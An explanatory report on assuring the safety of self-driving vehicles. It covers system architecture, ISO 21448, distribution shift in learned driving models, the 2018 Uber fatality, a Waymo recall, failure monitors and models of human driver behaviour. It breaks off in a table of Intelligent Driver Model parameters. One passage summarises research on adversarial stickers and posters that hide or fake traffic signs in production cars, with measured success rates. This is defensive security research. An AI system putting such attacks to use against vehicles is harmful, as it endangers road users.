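# Why autonomous vehicles need assurance against unexpected behaviour from machine learning and human drivers

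## How a self-driving system works and what assurance means

A self-driving vehicle does all the driving without a person watching the road. The hardware and software that do this make up its automated driving system, or ADS. The main self-driving vehicles today are robotaxis, which carry passengers through cities with nobody at the wheel. Fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, draws engineering lessons from more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

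A self-driving vehicle can cause harm even when nothing in it is broken. Much of its software learns its behaviour from data, and no set of training data covers every situation on the road. Nearby drivers may be impatient, distracted, timid or deliberately obstructive. Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe despite these hazards.

### One encounter, step by step

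Suppose a robotaxi is driving down a city street at 15 metres per second, about 54 km/h, when a car in the next lane, moving at a steady 10 metres per second, cuts in 10 metres ahead without signalling. The gap shrinks by 5 metres every second, so the robotaxi will hit the car in two seconds unless it slows, and everything the software does has to fit within that time. If the robotaxi brakes at once, a deceleration of 1.25 metres per second squared is enough to match the other car's speed before the gap closes, and passengers would barely notice. Waiting one second doubles the deceleration needed, and waiting a second and a half quadruples it to 5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking.

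A self-driving system starts by sensing its surroundings. Cameras pick up colours, signs and indicator lights. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the shape and position of other cars, and radar tracks their speed, even in heavy rain or fog. Waymo uses all three and says cameras alone are not enough for driverless service at scale, though the industry has debated this for years.

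Perception software then turns the measurements into a description of the scene, including each car's size, position and motion. Most systems also locate the vehicle on a stored map, which supplies the lane lines. The system next predicts where each road user will be over the next few seconds. The other car may stay in its lane, drift, or move across. The prediction depends partly on the other driver's character, because a driver about to force a gap and one who has not noticed the lane is ending can have the same position and speed.

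The planner uses the prediction to choose a manoeuvre, such as yielding, holding speed or changing lanes, and calculates the vehicle's exact path and speed for the next few moments. Control software converts this trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle. The other driver then reacts to the robotaxi's movement, and the cycle begins again.

That sequence comes from robotics. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) examined each stage to find what was holding the industry back. They judged sensing, perception and control to be largely mature, with slippery roads the main difficulty left in control. The weak stages were prediction and the choice of manoeuvre. Prediction inherits every error from earlier stages. It also cannot be separated from planning, because the robotaxi's actions change what the other driver does. A design that predicts first and plans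 afterwards ignores that effect, for example when another car cuts in.

### Separate modules and end-to-end networks

A learned component is a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. Early on, such components were used mainly for perception. By 2022, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre was describing machine learning as a key enabler of planning too (*Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, 2022). In Waymo's present system, a trained model both predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's own trajectories (*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, 2025). Of the stages above, control needs learning the least. Hawke and colleagues, who wanted to replace most of the classical design, still found conventional methods very effective at following a trajectory.

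Developers disagree about how to connect the parts of a self-driving system. In the older design, each job has its own module, with an output that engineers defined in advance and can inspect. Waymo says it once had separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, and that the combination became impossible to maintain as the service grew. Hawke and colleagues, who worked at the British company Wayve, argued that each hand-designed interface discards information. A person wheeling a bicycle, for example, may fit none of the categories that the next module accepts. They proposed an end-to-end design, in which one network learns to turn sensor data into intended motion and developers train it as a whole.

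End-to-end networks make mistakes harder to diagnose. If a modular robotaxi brakes late for the cut-in, engineers can check whether perception missed the car or prediction wrongly showed it staying in its lane. A pure end-to-end network leaves no such record. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued that even the largest models hallucinate, meaning that they produce confident falsehoods, and that there is no chance to hit refresh in a moving car. His argument calls for some caution because he was talking about competitors, but it is difficult to trace a decision through a single large network.

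In practice the camps have moved towards each other. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes Waymo's system as a hybrid. One part fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that produces predictions and trajectories. Developers can train the whole chain together, yet it still outputs explicit objects and lanes that other software can check. A separate validation layer compares each proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic law before the vehicle follows it. Waymo calls that layer AI-based as well, so learned software is partly checking other learned software. Hawke and colleagues, for their part, accepted that simpler, more interpretable safeguards should accompany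 the network.

These networks do not learn while driving, at least in regulated safety systems. According to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, retraining produces a new version of the system, which needs fresh validation before it is released as an update. Any judgement that a vehicle is safe therefore applies to one version of its software.

### Driverless vehicles, driver assistance and the operational design domain

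Many cars on sale can steer and brake automatically on a motorway but are not self-driving. The usual way to mark the boundary is the six-level scale in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts systems by how driving tasks are divided between the human and the system.

| Level | The system's part | The person's part | Conditions |
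|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | No lasting share in the driving | Does all of it | None to set |
| 1, driver assistance | Shares the work of steering and controlling speed | Watches the road and does the rest | Limited |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in when needed | Limited |
| 3, conditional | Drives and watches the road | Stays ready to take over | Limited |
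| 4, high | Drives, and copes alone when something goes wrong | None | Limited |
| 5, full | As at Level 4 | None | Unlimited |

The term automated driving system (ADS) covers Levels 3 to 5, and robotaxis operate at Level 4. A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can change levels during a trip. It also describes the roles the design assigns to the person and the system, regardless of what people actually do. A driver who stops looking at the road with cruise control on is still the driver. Under European rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, assistance never replaces the driver, while an ADS has to manage every situation reasonably expected in its conditions without the driver's help. In the cut-in, a driver may catch the mistake if a Level 2 system reacts late, but a Level 4 system has no such backup.

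The last column lists the operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer designed the system to drive in. A robotaxi's domain might include one city's streets up to a certain speed and exclude snow. Defining the domain makes assurance manageable because nobody has to show that the vehicle is safe everywhere.

The operational design domain contains no definition of traffic behaviour, as WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, pointed out in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), its drafting proposal for new United Nations rules. Two cities can have the same road types, speed limits and climate while their drivers leave very different gaps between vehicles. A later proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would have the developer amend its safety argument before operating the system where drivers behave differently from those it has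 been shown to handle.

### Harm without a fault

Car makers have long followed ISO 26262, a standard for functional safety. Engineers list the ways an electrical or electronic part could malfunction, ask what harm would follow, and design against it. The method suits a brake controller, whose correct behaviour they can write down. It also assumes, as ISO (2022) states, that the intended function is itself safe and that danger comes from departures from it.

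In the cut-in example, the robotaxi could hit the other car even if its cameras were clean, its computer ran without error and its brakes did what the software commanded. This could happen if the prediction model gave a low probability to a lane change without a signal, so the planner waited. Investigators would find no fault, because the system worked as built.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cases like this. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings in what the system is meant to do or in how well it can do it. A shortcoming may be in the specification, such as a following-distance rule that leaves too little room, or in performance, such as a sensor's short range or a classifier's poor accuracy. Either kind can have no effect until a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition,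 exposes it. One of the standard's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the motorway. The shortcoming is the classifier's inaccuracy, and the triggering condition is the sign's appearance in that location.

The standard describes such shortcomings as especially relevant to machine learning, and it lists other road users and their reasonably foreseeable misuse among the causes. It does not cover hacking, and its definition of misuse excludes using the system with intent to cause harm. A driver who boxes in a robotaxi for fun is a borderline case.

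To organise the work, ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives the usual numbering, to which the cut-in supplies examples:

- **Area 1, known and safe.** Testers have run cut-ins with a generous gap, and the vehicle copes.
- **Area 2, known and hazardous.** Testers have found that it brakes late when a motorcycle cuts in at dusk.
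- **Area 3, unknown and hazardous.** Some other kind of cut-in would also defeat it, and nobody has met or imagined that one yet.
- **Area 4, unknown and safe.** The vehicle would handle many situations that nobody has tried.

Testing and analysis move situations from area 3 to area 2, but this alone doesn't make any ride safer. To remove the danger, an engineer still has to repair the system or restrict the operational design domain so that the situation no longer arises.

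The size of an area in the scheme represents the number of scenarios in it, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes, so a larger area isn't necessarily riskier. One frequent, deadly scenario can carry more risk than hundreds of rare, mild ones. Developers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios directly and show through statistical testing that the risk of unknown ones is low enough. The standard gives no way to measure how large the hazardous set is or how probable its scenarios are. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no metric for either quantity.

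### Chance and ignorance

Area 3 covers what the developer does not know. A vehicle also faces uncertainty that study cannot remove, which needs a different remedy.

Suppose that 3 in every 100 drivers stuck behind a parked van will force their way into the next lane. Even a perfect model of those drivers could predict only that rate, not which drivers will do it. Statisticians call this randomness in the world itself aleatory uncertainty. More data will not reduce it, so the planner has to allow for it, for instance by leaving more room beside a blocked lane.

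Now suppose the developer trained the model in a city where 3 per cent is right, and the robotaxi moves to one where the true figure is 15 per cent. The model's error there comes from epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that data from the new city would reduce. Simon Burton, then a safety director at the supplier Bosch, gives a purer example in the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world*. In 2017 Volvo brought a system trained on deer and elk to Australia. The system could not interpret the movements of kangaroos, which are no more random than those of elk, because it had not been trained on them.

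Other drivers contribute both chance and gaps in the developer's knowledge. At the moment of the cut-in, the driver's choice is a matter of chance given what the robotaxi's sensors can detect. The habits behind that choice, such as how small a gap local drivers accept or how they treat a car with nobody in it, are facts that a developer could learn but may not know. Better sensors can move the boundary between the two. For example, a camera that can detect the driver glancing over a shoulder makes the choice partly predictable.

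### From confidence to a safety case

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) takes its definition of assurance from an ISO standard: "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". For a learned component, the claim can take this form:

P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC

Here *i* is an input, such as the sensor readings during a cut-in, and *M(i)* is the model's output for that input. *A(i)* holds when the input meets the developer's assumptions, such as the vehicle being inside its operational design domain. *G* is the guarantee, for example that the estimated position of the other car is within 20 centimetres of its true position. The model is acceptably safe if the probability of meeting the guarantee, given the assumptions, is at least the acceptance criterion *AC*.

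A self-driving system's probability of failure is hard to establish because it depends on how often each input occurs. Suppose a system fails in 1 of every 10,000 aggressive cut-ins and never otherwise. In a city where 1 encounter in 1,000 is an aggressive cut-in, it fails once in 10 million encounters. In a city where 1 in 100 is, the same software fails once in a million, ten times as often. A developer who correctly measured the failure rate in the first city could still be wrong about the second, and better statistics from the first city would not correct the error. Someone has to give reasons to believe that the test traffic resembles the traffic the system will meet in use.

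Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the United Nations rules, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The rules require evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, which ISO defines as risk that is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts. Engineers therefore cannot determine by measurement what failure rate is acceptable, though they can estimate how often a robotaxi will mishandle another vehicle cutting in front of it.

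## How learned components produce unexpected behaviour

Developers usually judge a learned component by its average error on recordings held back from training. An average counts each situation in proportion to how often it occurs, so it can hide complete failure in a rare one. Suppose a prediction model is right about 99.9 per cent of the cars around it, and 1 car in 10,000 cuts in without signalling. If the model got all of those cut-ins wrong, its score would drop by at most 0.01 percentage points. Training also neglects rare situations, because it adjusts the network to reduce total error, and a case that adds almost nothing to that total has almost no influence on the result.

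Recordings of good driving are also short of dangerous moments, because good drivers avoid them. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) examined SimLingo, an end-to-end network that drives from camera images in a simulator. They looked at time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if neither changed course. SimLingo's training data came from an expert driving program and contained few near-collisions, so it had few examples of how to prevent one or recover from one. When SimLingo drove by itself, near-collisions were common, and collisions accounted for about 80 per cent of the routes it failed.

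### Distribution shift

Some situations, such as the encounters with kangaroos that confused Volvo's system, are missing from the training data. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations in training and those in use.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, measured how unfamiliar situations affect learned driving models in CARLA, a simulator widely used in driving research. They built 100 pairs of short routes. Each pair has a familiar route and a changed version with the same location and traffic but one different feature, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. Across seven models, the success rate was on average 22.8 per cent lower, in relative terms, on the changed routes than on the familiar ones. The success rate of one model, SimLingo, fell from 79.3 to 55.0 per cent.

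One of the models, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it makes no perception errors. It scored 100 at steering around construction sites, but 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. Another model failed completely when the warning sign was missing. Both had learned to associate a familiar object with a lane change instead of checking whether the lane ahead was free.

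SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 relied on a similar shortcut when responding to other drivers. In one familiar scenario, an emergency vehicle takes the right of way. When an ordinary car made the same movement instead, both models crashed noticeably more often, apparently because only emergency vehicles had ignored the normal right of way in their training.

The loss depended heavily on the task. The four strongest models lost only 7.2 per cent of a score combining driving quality and success when they needed to slow down for something unfamiliar ahead. They lost 53.6 per cent when the situation called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. They tended to keep following the lane instead of stopping. CARLA's graphics and traffic are only roughly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation, so the percentages don't apply to robotaxis.

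### Errors that pass from stage to stage

In a modular system, each stage passes its errors to the next, so a small early error can become dangerous by the time the vehicle acts.

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running a driving system that Uber was developing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, there was no crosswalk, and the vehicle was travelling at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second). An operator sat at the wheel to intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's output from the vehicle's records.

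| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's path |
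| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the system mispredicted her path because of how it used classifications. Whenever an object's class changed, the system ignored the object's previously tracked positions. It also assigned each class a typical goal. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane, but gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Each time the label changed, the system therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no past movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

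The planner's rules used up the remaining time. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how fast it could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the car could not avoid a collision within these limits, and in that case the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown. The vehicle hit her at 39 miles per hour.

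A correct forecast 3.9 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was 74 metres away, would have left room to stop. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle would have travelled 20 metres during the one-second delay and about 42 more while braking to a stop within Uber's limits.

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and Uber's test fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times. The software was only part of the NTSB's explanation. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with ideal sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history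 when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

Two Waymo collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023 involved a prediction error. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo submitted to the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turning lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane, where a Waymo robotaxi was approaching from behind. The robotaxi wrongly predicted the pickup's motion, and its front left side struck the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds, and nobody was hurt.

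Waymo (2024) attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. The recall report leaves the cause field blank, so the exact fault inside the model is not public. A likely explanation is that, unlike this vehicle, almost every vehicle in the training data moves roughly in the direction it faces.

Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, yet it caused two collisions within minutes. Robotaxis run the same software, so if one misjudges a situation, the next will probably misjudge it too, whereas two human drivers would judge it separately. Shared software also helps with repairs. Waymo had updated all 444 recalled vehicles by 12 January 2024.

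### Small errors that build up

A driving network often learns by imitation. Developers train it to reproduce what a human or expert program did in recorded situations. Its errors can compound, but only when the network itself is driving. Suppose the robotaxi in the cut-in brakes a little later than a human would have. It is now slightly closer to the other car than any careful driver in the recordings, so it has fewer examples to draw on and its next decision is likely to be worse. That decision takes it further from the situations in the recordings.

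*DriveMLP* (2026) gives a standard bound on the damage:

J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ 2T²ε

Here J is the total performance over a drive of T decisions, π\* is the expert and π is the network that copies it. ε is the network's average error per decision in situations that the expert would reach. T is squared because a longer drive has both more chances for a first mistake and more later decisions that the mistake can spoil. Doubling the length of the drive doubles both, so the worst-case loss is four times as large. The formula is an upper limit. A network that recovers well from its mistakes stays far below it, but a small ε alone gives no assurance that the network will recover.

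Tests on recorded data, called open-loop tests, measure something close to ε. At every moment, the network receives the situation that the original driver reached, regardless of what the network would have done a second earlier. In a closed-loop test, the network drives, in simulation or on the road, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. According to *LaWanle* (2026), a model can score well on position error in nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, by simply continuing the car's present motion. That works well for most of a recording but fails when a car cuts in.

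The two kinds of test agree to some extent. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between them, and suggested that part of the remaining gap comes from deviations that are harmless over a four-second test but grow over a route lasting several minutes. The open-loop score also rewarded defensive driving too much and penalised aggressive manoeuvres too little. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which compared five end-to-end models, the model with the lowest average position error did not drive best. The model that drove best completed only 47 per cent of its closed-loop tests.

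One remedy is to train the network on situations that its own driving creates. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the network drives in a simulator, an expert program demonstrates what to do in the situations it reaches, and developers add those demonstrations to the training data. After Zhong and colleagues used a version of this method on SimLingo, its success rate on *Fail2Drive*'s changed routes rose from 55 to 66 per cent, and its score on a set of long routes rose from 22 to 44. SimLingo still failed about a third of the changed routes. A network trained in simulation may also overfit to the simulated drivers around it.

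### Altered signs and objects

People can also create unfamiliar input deliberately. An image-recognition network responds to patterns that a person would ignore or take for graffiti. Researchers have shown that a suitable pattern on a sticker or poster can make a network miss a real traffic sign or report one that isn't there.

Most of those demonstrations used research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, written for a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four production car models from leading US brands. They tried to hide signs using 30 combinations of sign, attack method, research model and car, and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, against an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Against certain functions, however, an attack worked every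 time.

Part of the explanation seems to be that once these cars detect a sign, they remember it until they have passed it. An attack therefore has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it. If an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each of ten independent moments, it succeeds at all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. With false signs, the same memory helps the attacker, since a single detection is enough. Wang and colleagues measured driver assistance, so their figures do not give a rate for robotaxis, which combine cameras with other sensors and maps.

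Extra sensors help only if the software makes good use of them. *Fail2Drive* includes a wall across the road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road on it. All four of the strongest models fell from near-perfect scores to zero. One of them had lidar, which measures the distance to a wall whatever picture is on it.

### Noticing unfamiliar input while driving

If software could detect unfamiliar input early enough, the vehicle could slow down, stop or switch to a simpler backup. An out-of-distribution detector compares incoming data with the data used in training. Some detectors measure how far the network's internal features are from those of the nearest training examples. Others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained only on sunny roads reconstructs a snowy one badly, and a large error serves as the warning. *Out-of-Distribution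 Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, says that monitors need to catch slow drift as well as sudden change. For a robotaxi, examples could be a gradual change in how local people drive and a camera suddenly blinded by low sun.

In a different approach, called an ensemble, developers train several copies of the same network on the same data from different random starting points. The copies learn nearly the same answer where data are plentiful but may disagree where data are missing, so a wide spread between their outputs is a sign of unfamiliar input. The spread estimates epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce.

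Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested both methods on a network that keeps a simulated car in its lane at 30 miles per hour. They set the alarm threshold from normal sunny driving, then used snow, fog, darkness and deliberately flawed networks to produce 265 failures. An ensemble of 50 networks warned of 94 per cent of the failures on average, and about 4 per cent of its warnings were false. An autoencoder caught 79 per cent, with 40 per cent of its warnings false. The ensemble caught every failure one second ahead. Three seconds ahead it caught 84 per cent, and only 70 per cent in the milder bad weather. An ensemble of five networks caught as many failures on average as the ensemble of 50, but 22 per cent of its warnings were false.

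Those results are impressive, but the setting was easy, with one task and no unpredictable drivers nearby. Detecting a planner's failures in more varied traffic has proved much harder. At the most sensitive setting for one planner, the monitor in *Centaur* (2025) identified 47.2 per cent of failures, but its overall accuracy in separating failures from successes was only 34.9 per cent. A stricter setting raised the accuracy to 71.2 per cent but identified just 7.4 per cent of failures. Because failures are rare, a monitor that almost never raises an alarm can still have high accuracy.

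A false alarm can be dangerous if it makes the vehicle brake hard on a busy road. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore counts false alarms over driving time. The planners produced a plan leading to a collision once every 26 to 45 seconds, and the monitors raised false alarms about as often. The test data contains only 50 minutes of driving, which is too little to measure a rate that passengers might tolerate, such as one false alarm an hour.

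Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the warning. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor that compares each forecast of another car's path with what the car then does. The user controls the trade-off by setting how many false alarms to accept. In the two-second cut-in, a monitor of this kind could react only after the forecast had gone wrong. Uber's one-second delay in braking was a crude way to reduce false alarms.

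### Wrong without a sign of doubt

A neural network can give a badly wrong output with high confidence. A classifier whose only classes are vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles typically divides all of its probability among those three, whatever is in front of the camera. An object detector can also miss an object entirely, so later stages receive no low-confidence detection to handle cautiously.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, studied such silent misses in everyday photographs. Their detector found 64.3 per cent of the people. They added a monitor that compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model and rejects an image when the two do not match. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images the monitor accepted, a large improvement,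 but still missed about one in six.

Ensembles have a blind spot that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose the networks are forecasting how far the other car will move sideways in the next second. Write the forecast of network *k* as

f_k = y + b + e_k

where *y* is the true distance, *b* is an error that all the networks share, and *e_k* is the error peculiar to that network. The ensemble measures uncertainty by how far each forecast lies from the average. In that subtraction *y* and *b* both cancel, leaving only differences between the individual errors. If every network forecasts that the car will stay in its lane, give or take 10 centimetres, and it moves 2 metres across, the measured uncertainty is about 10 centimetres.

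The networks are likely to share errors because they learn from the same data, with the same gaps. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), for example, ten networks predicted how a bumper beam would deform in a crash. In one test they agreed closely, but the correct result lay inside their uncertainty band for only 5 per cent of the event. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports the same kind of failure in simulated driving. The car changed lanes during a right turn, ignored a vehicle on its right and caused a collision, but the measured uncertainty did not rise beforehand.

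Even when the networks disagree, the planner can misuse the result. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes cases in which one model predicted that a car would go straight and another that it would turn. The average of the two forecasts was a path between them that no driver would take. The spread between the forecasts marked the average as unreliable, but that helps only if the planner acts on the spread.

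### Learned driving and hand-written rules

In Tempe, the unstable labels caused harm through rules that engineers had written for when to discard an object's history and how to predict where each class of object would go. The failures of learned components are therefore not a reason for developers to return to hand-written rules.

Driving software has since moved away from that design. The sensor-fusion part of Waymo's current model passes on a rich numerical description of the scene along with its list of objects. Later stages therefore receive more than a single label, which should make a repeat of the Tempe sequence less likely. Waymo argues that data, rather than "brittle human priors", should determine what is relevant. Its vision-language model is too slow for real-time control and weak at spatial reasoning, so it supplies hints to the faster part of the system instead of driving the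 car.

Hawke and colleagues argued that a rule-based planner is brittle because its designers have to anticipate each situation, while a learned driver can generalise from one kind of bicycle to another, or from one city to another. They offered no measurements, and they listed generalising to new situations and recognising uncertainty among the unsolved problems.

Later experiments give the argument some support. In *Fail2Drive*, models lost little performance when they had to slow for unfamiliar things, which shows that part of what they learned transfers. Two of them often braked correctly for animals absent from their training, especially those with long, human-like legs, but were more likely to miss pigs and crocodiles. Extra training on other routes improved SimLingo's performance on unfamiliar ones.

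Zhong and colleagues also found a weakness in the rule-based expert they used as a teacher, although it has exact information from the simulator and a near-perfect score on a standard test. They took situations in which SimLingo was about to crash and calculated what would happen if the car followed the expert's plan instead. The car would still have crashed in about 30 per cent of them. One reason was that the expert's rules responded to most moving hazards by braking along a fixed route, but some required steering.

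A rule-based program lost only 1.8 per cent of its success rate on *Fail2Drive*'s changed routes, far less than any learned model. But the researchers had extended its rules to cover those scenes. The result therefore shows that the scenes are solvable, but it is little evidence of how well a rule-based program handles unexpected ones. None of these experiments compares the two approaches on real roads. Waymo has tried pure end-to-end systems, and Thirumalai told Axios that they could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale at which it operates.

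## How aggressive, distracted, hesitant and malicious drivers differ

Even a robotaxi with perfect perception would have to guess what other drivers will do. In the two-second cut-in, the other car's first movement can look the same whoever is driving, but what happens next depends on the driver. An aggressive driver has usually seen the robotaxi and expects it to brake. A distracted driver may not know it is there, so may not respond to a horn or a change of speed. A hesitant driver may start to change lanes, lose confidence and stop partway across the lane line. A malicious driver cuts in to make the robotaxi brake, and may then brake as well.

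These labels describe how someone is driving at a given moment, and several can apply to the same person in a single trip. In *PersonaDrive*, Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to drive simulated routes once conservatively, once neutrally and once aggressively. A driving agent that drew on recordings of these drives was on average 19.8 per cent faster in the aggressive style than in the conservative one. People may exaggerate a driving style when asked to adopt it, so the figure is weak evidence of how much ordinary drivers vary.

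### What the crash figures cover

In the United States, 39,254 people died in traffic crashes in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver (at least 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood) killed 11,904 of them (30 per cent). Speeding-related crashes killed 11,288 (29 per cent), and crashes with a driver recorded as distracted killed 3,208 (8 per cent). Early estimates from NHTSA (2026) put the number of fatal speeding-related crashes 11 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2024.

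Adding those shares together would count some deaths twice. NHTSA's *Speeding* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of speeding drivers in fatal crashes were also alcohol-impaired, compared with 17 per cent of the other drivers. The overlap is larger at night. On weekdays, 57 per cent of speeding drivers in fatal crashes between midnight and 3 a.m. were impaired, compared with 14 per cent between 6 and 9 a.m. A developer that tested mainly by day could therefore underestimate the risk a robotaxi will face from impaired drivers at night.

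The distraction figure is probably much too low. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) notes that police report forms differ between places and that some have no field for distraction. It also cites an estimate, based on observation of ordinary driving, that linked distraction to 29 per cent of all crashes and 10,546 deaths in 2019. Nearly half of the people killed in the distraction crashes recorded for 2024 were outside the distracted driver's vehicle, as a robotaxi's passengers would be.

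Roadside observation is a better guide than crash totals to how often a robotaxi will meet each kind of driver, because most bad driving ends without a crash. In 2024, 4.5 per cent of passenger vehicle drivers were visibly handling an electronic device, up from 3.0 per cent a year earlier, according to NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* (2026). If drivers do this independently of one another, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least one of 20 drivers around a robotaxi is handling a device.

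Hesitation and deliberate obstruction are harder to count. Neither is among NHTSA's three main behavioural concerns, which are alcohol, speeding and unworn seat belts, and a driver who stops needlessly at a junction usually leaves nothing for the police to record.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

To predict or simulate drivers, engineers need a description of driving that a computer can run. The most common starting point is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which calculates how a driver speeds up or slows down behind another vehicle. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, presented the model and used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. The driver's acceleration is

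dv/dt = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)² ]

and the gap the driver wants is

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

In the first equation, *v* is the driver's speed, *v₀* the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and *a* the maximum acceleration. On an empty road the last term is zero, so the car accelerates until *v* reaches *v₀*. The exponent δ, usually 4, sets how sharply acceleration falls near that speed. The last term compares the desired gap *s\** with the actual gap *s* and makes the driver brake when the car in front is too close. Because of the square, halving *s* quadruples the term.

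The desired gap has three parts. The first, *s₀*, is the distance the driver keeps in standing traffic. The time headway, *T*, adds more distance the faster the car is going. The third part makes the driver start slowing earlier when approaching something slow. It depends on Δv, how fast the driver is closing on the car ahead, and on *b*, the braking the driver finds comfortable. A driver with a large *b* is willing to brake hard, so this part shrinks and braking begins later.

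A programmer makes the driver timid or aggressive by changing these numbers. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) found settings for three styles by running simulations and measuring the resulting behaviour. The first four rows below give its values. The last two rows follow from the equations for a driver travelling at 15 metres per second who would prefer 30.

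| | Aggressive | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time headway, T | 0.5 s | 1 s | 3 s |
| Gap in standing traffic, s₀ | 1 m | 2 m | 6 m |
| Maximum acceleration, a | 7 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking, b | 12 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
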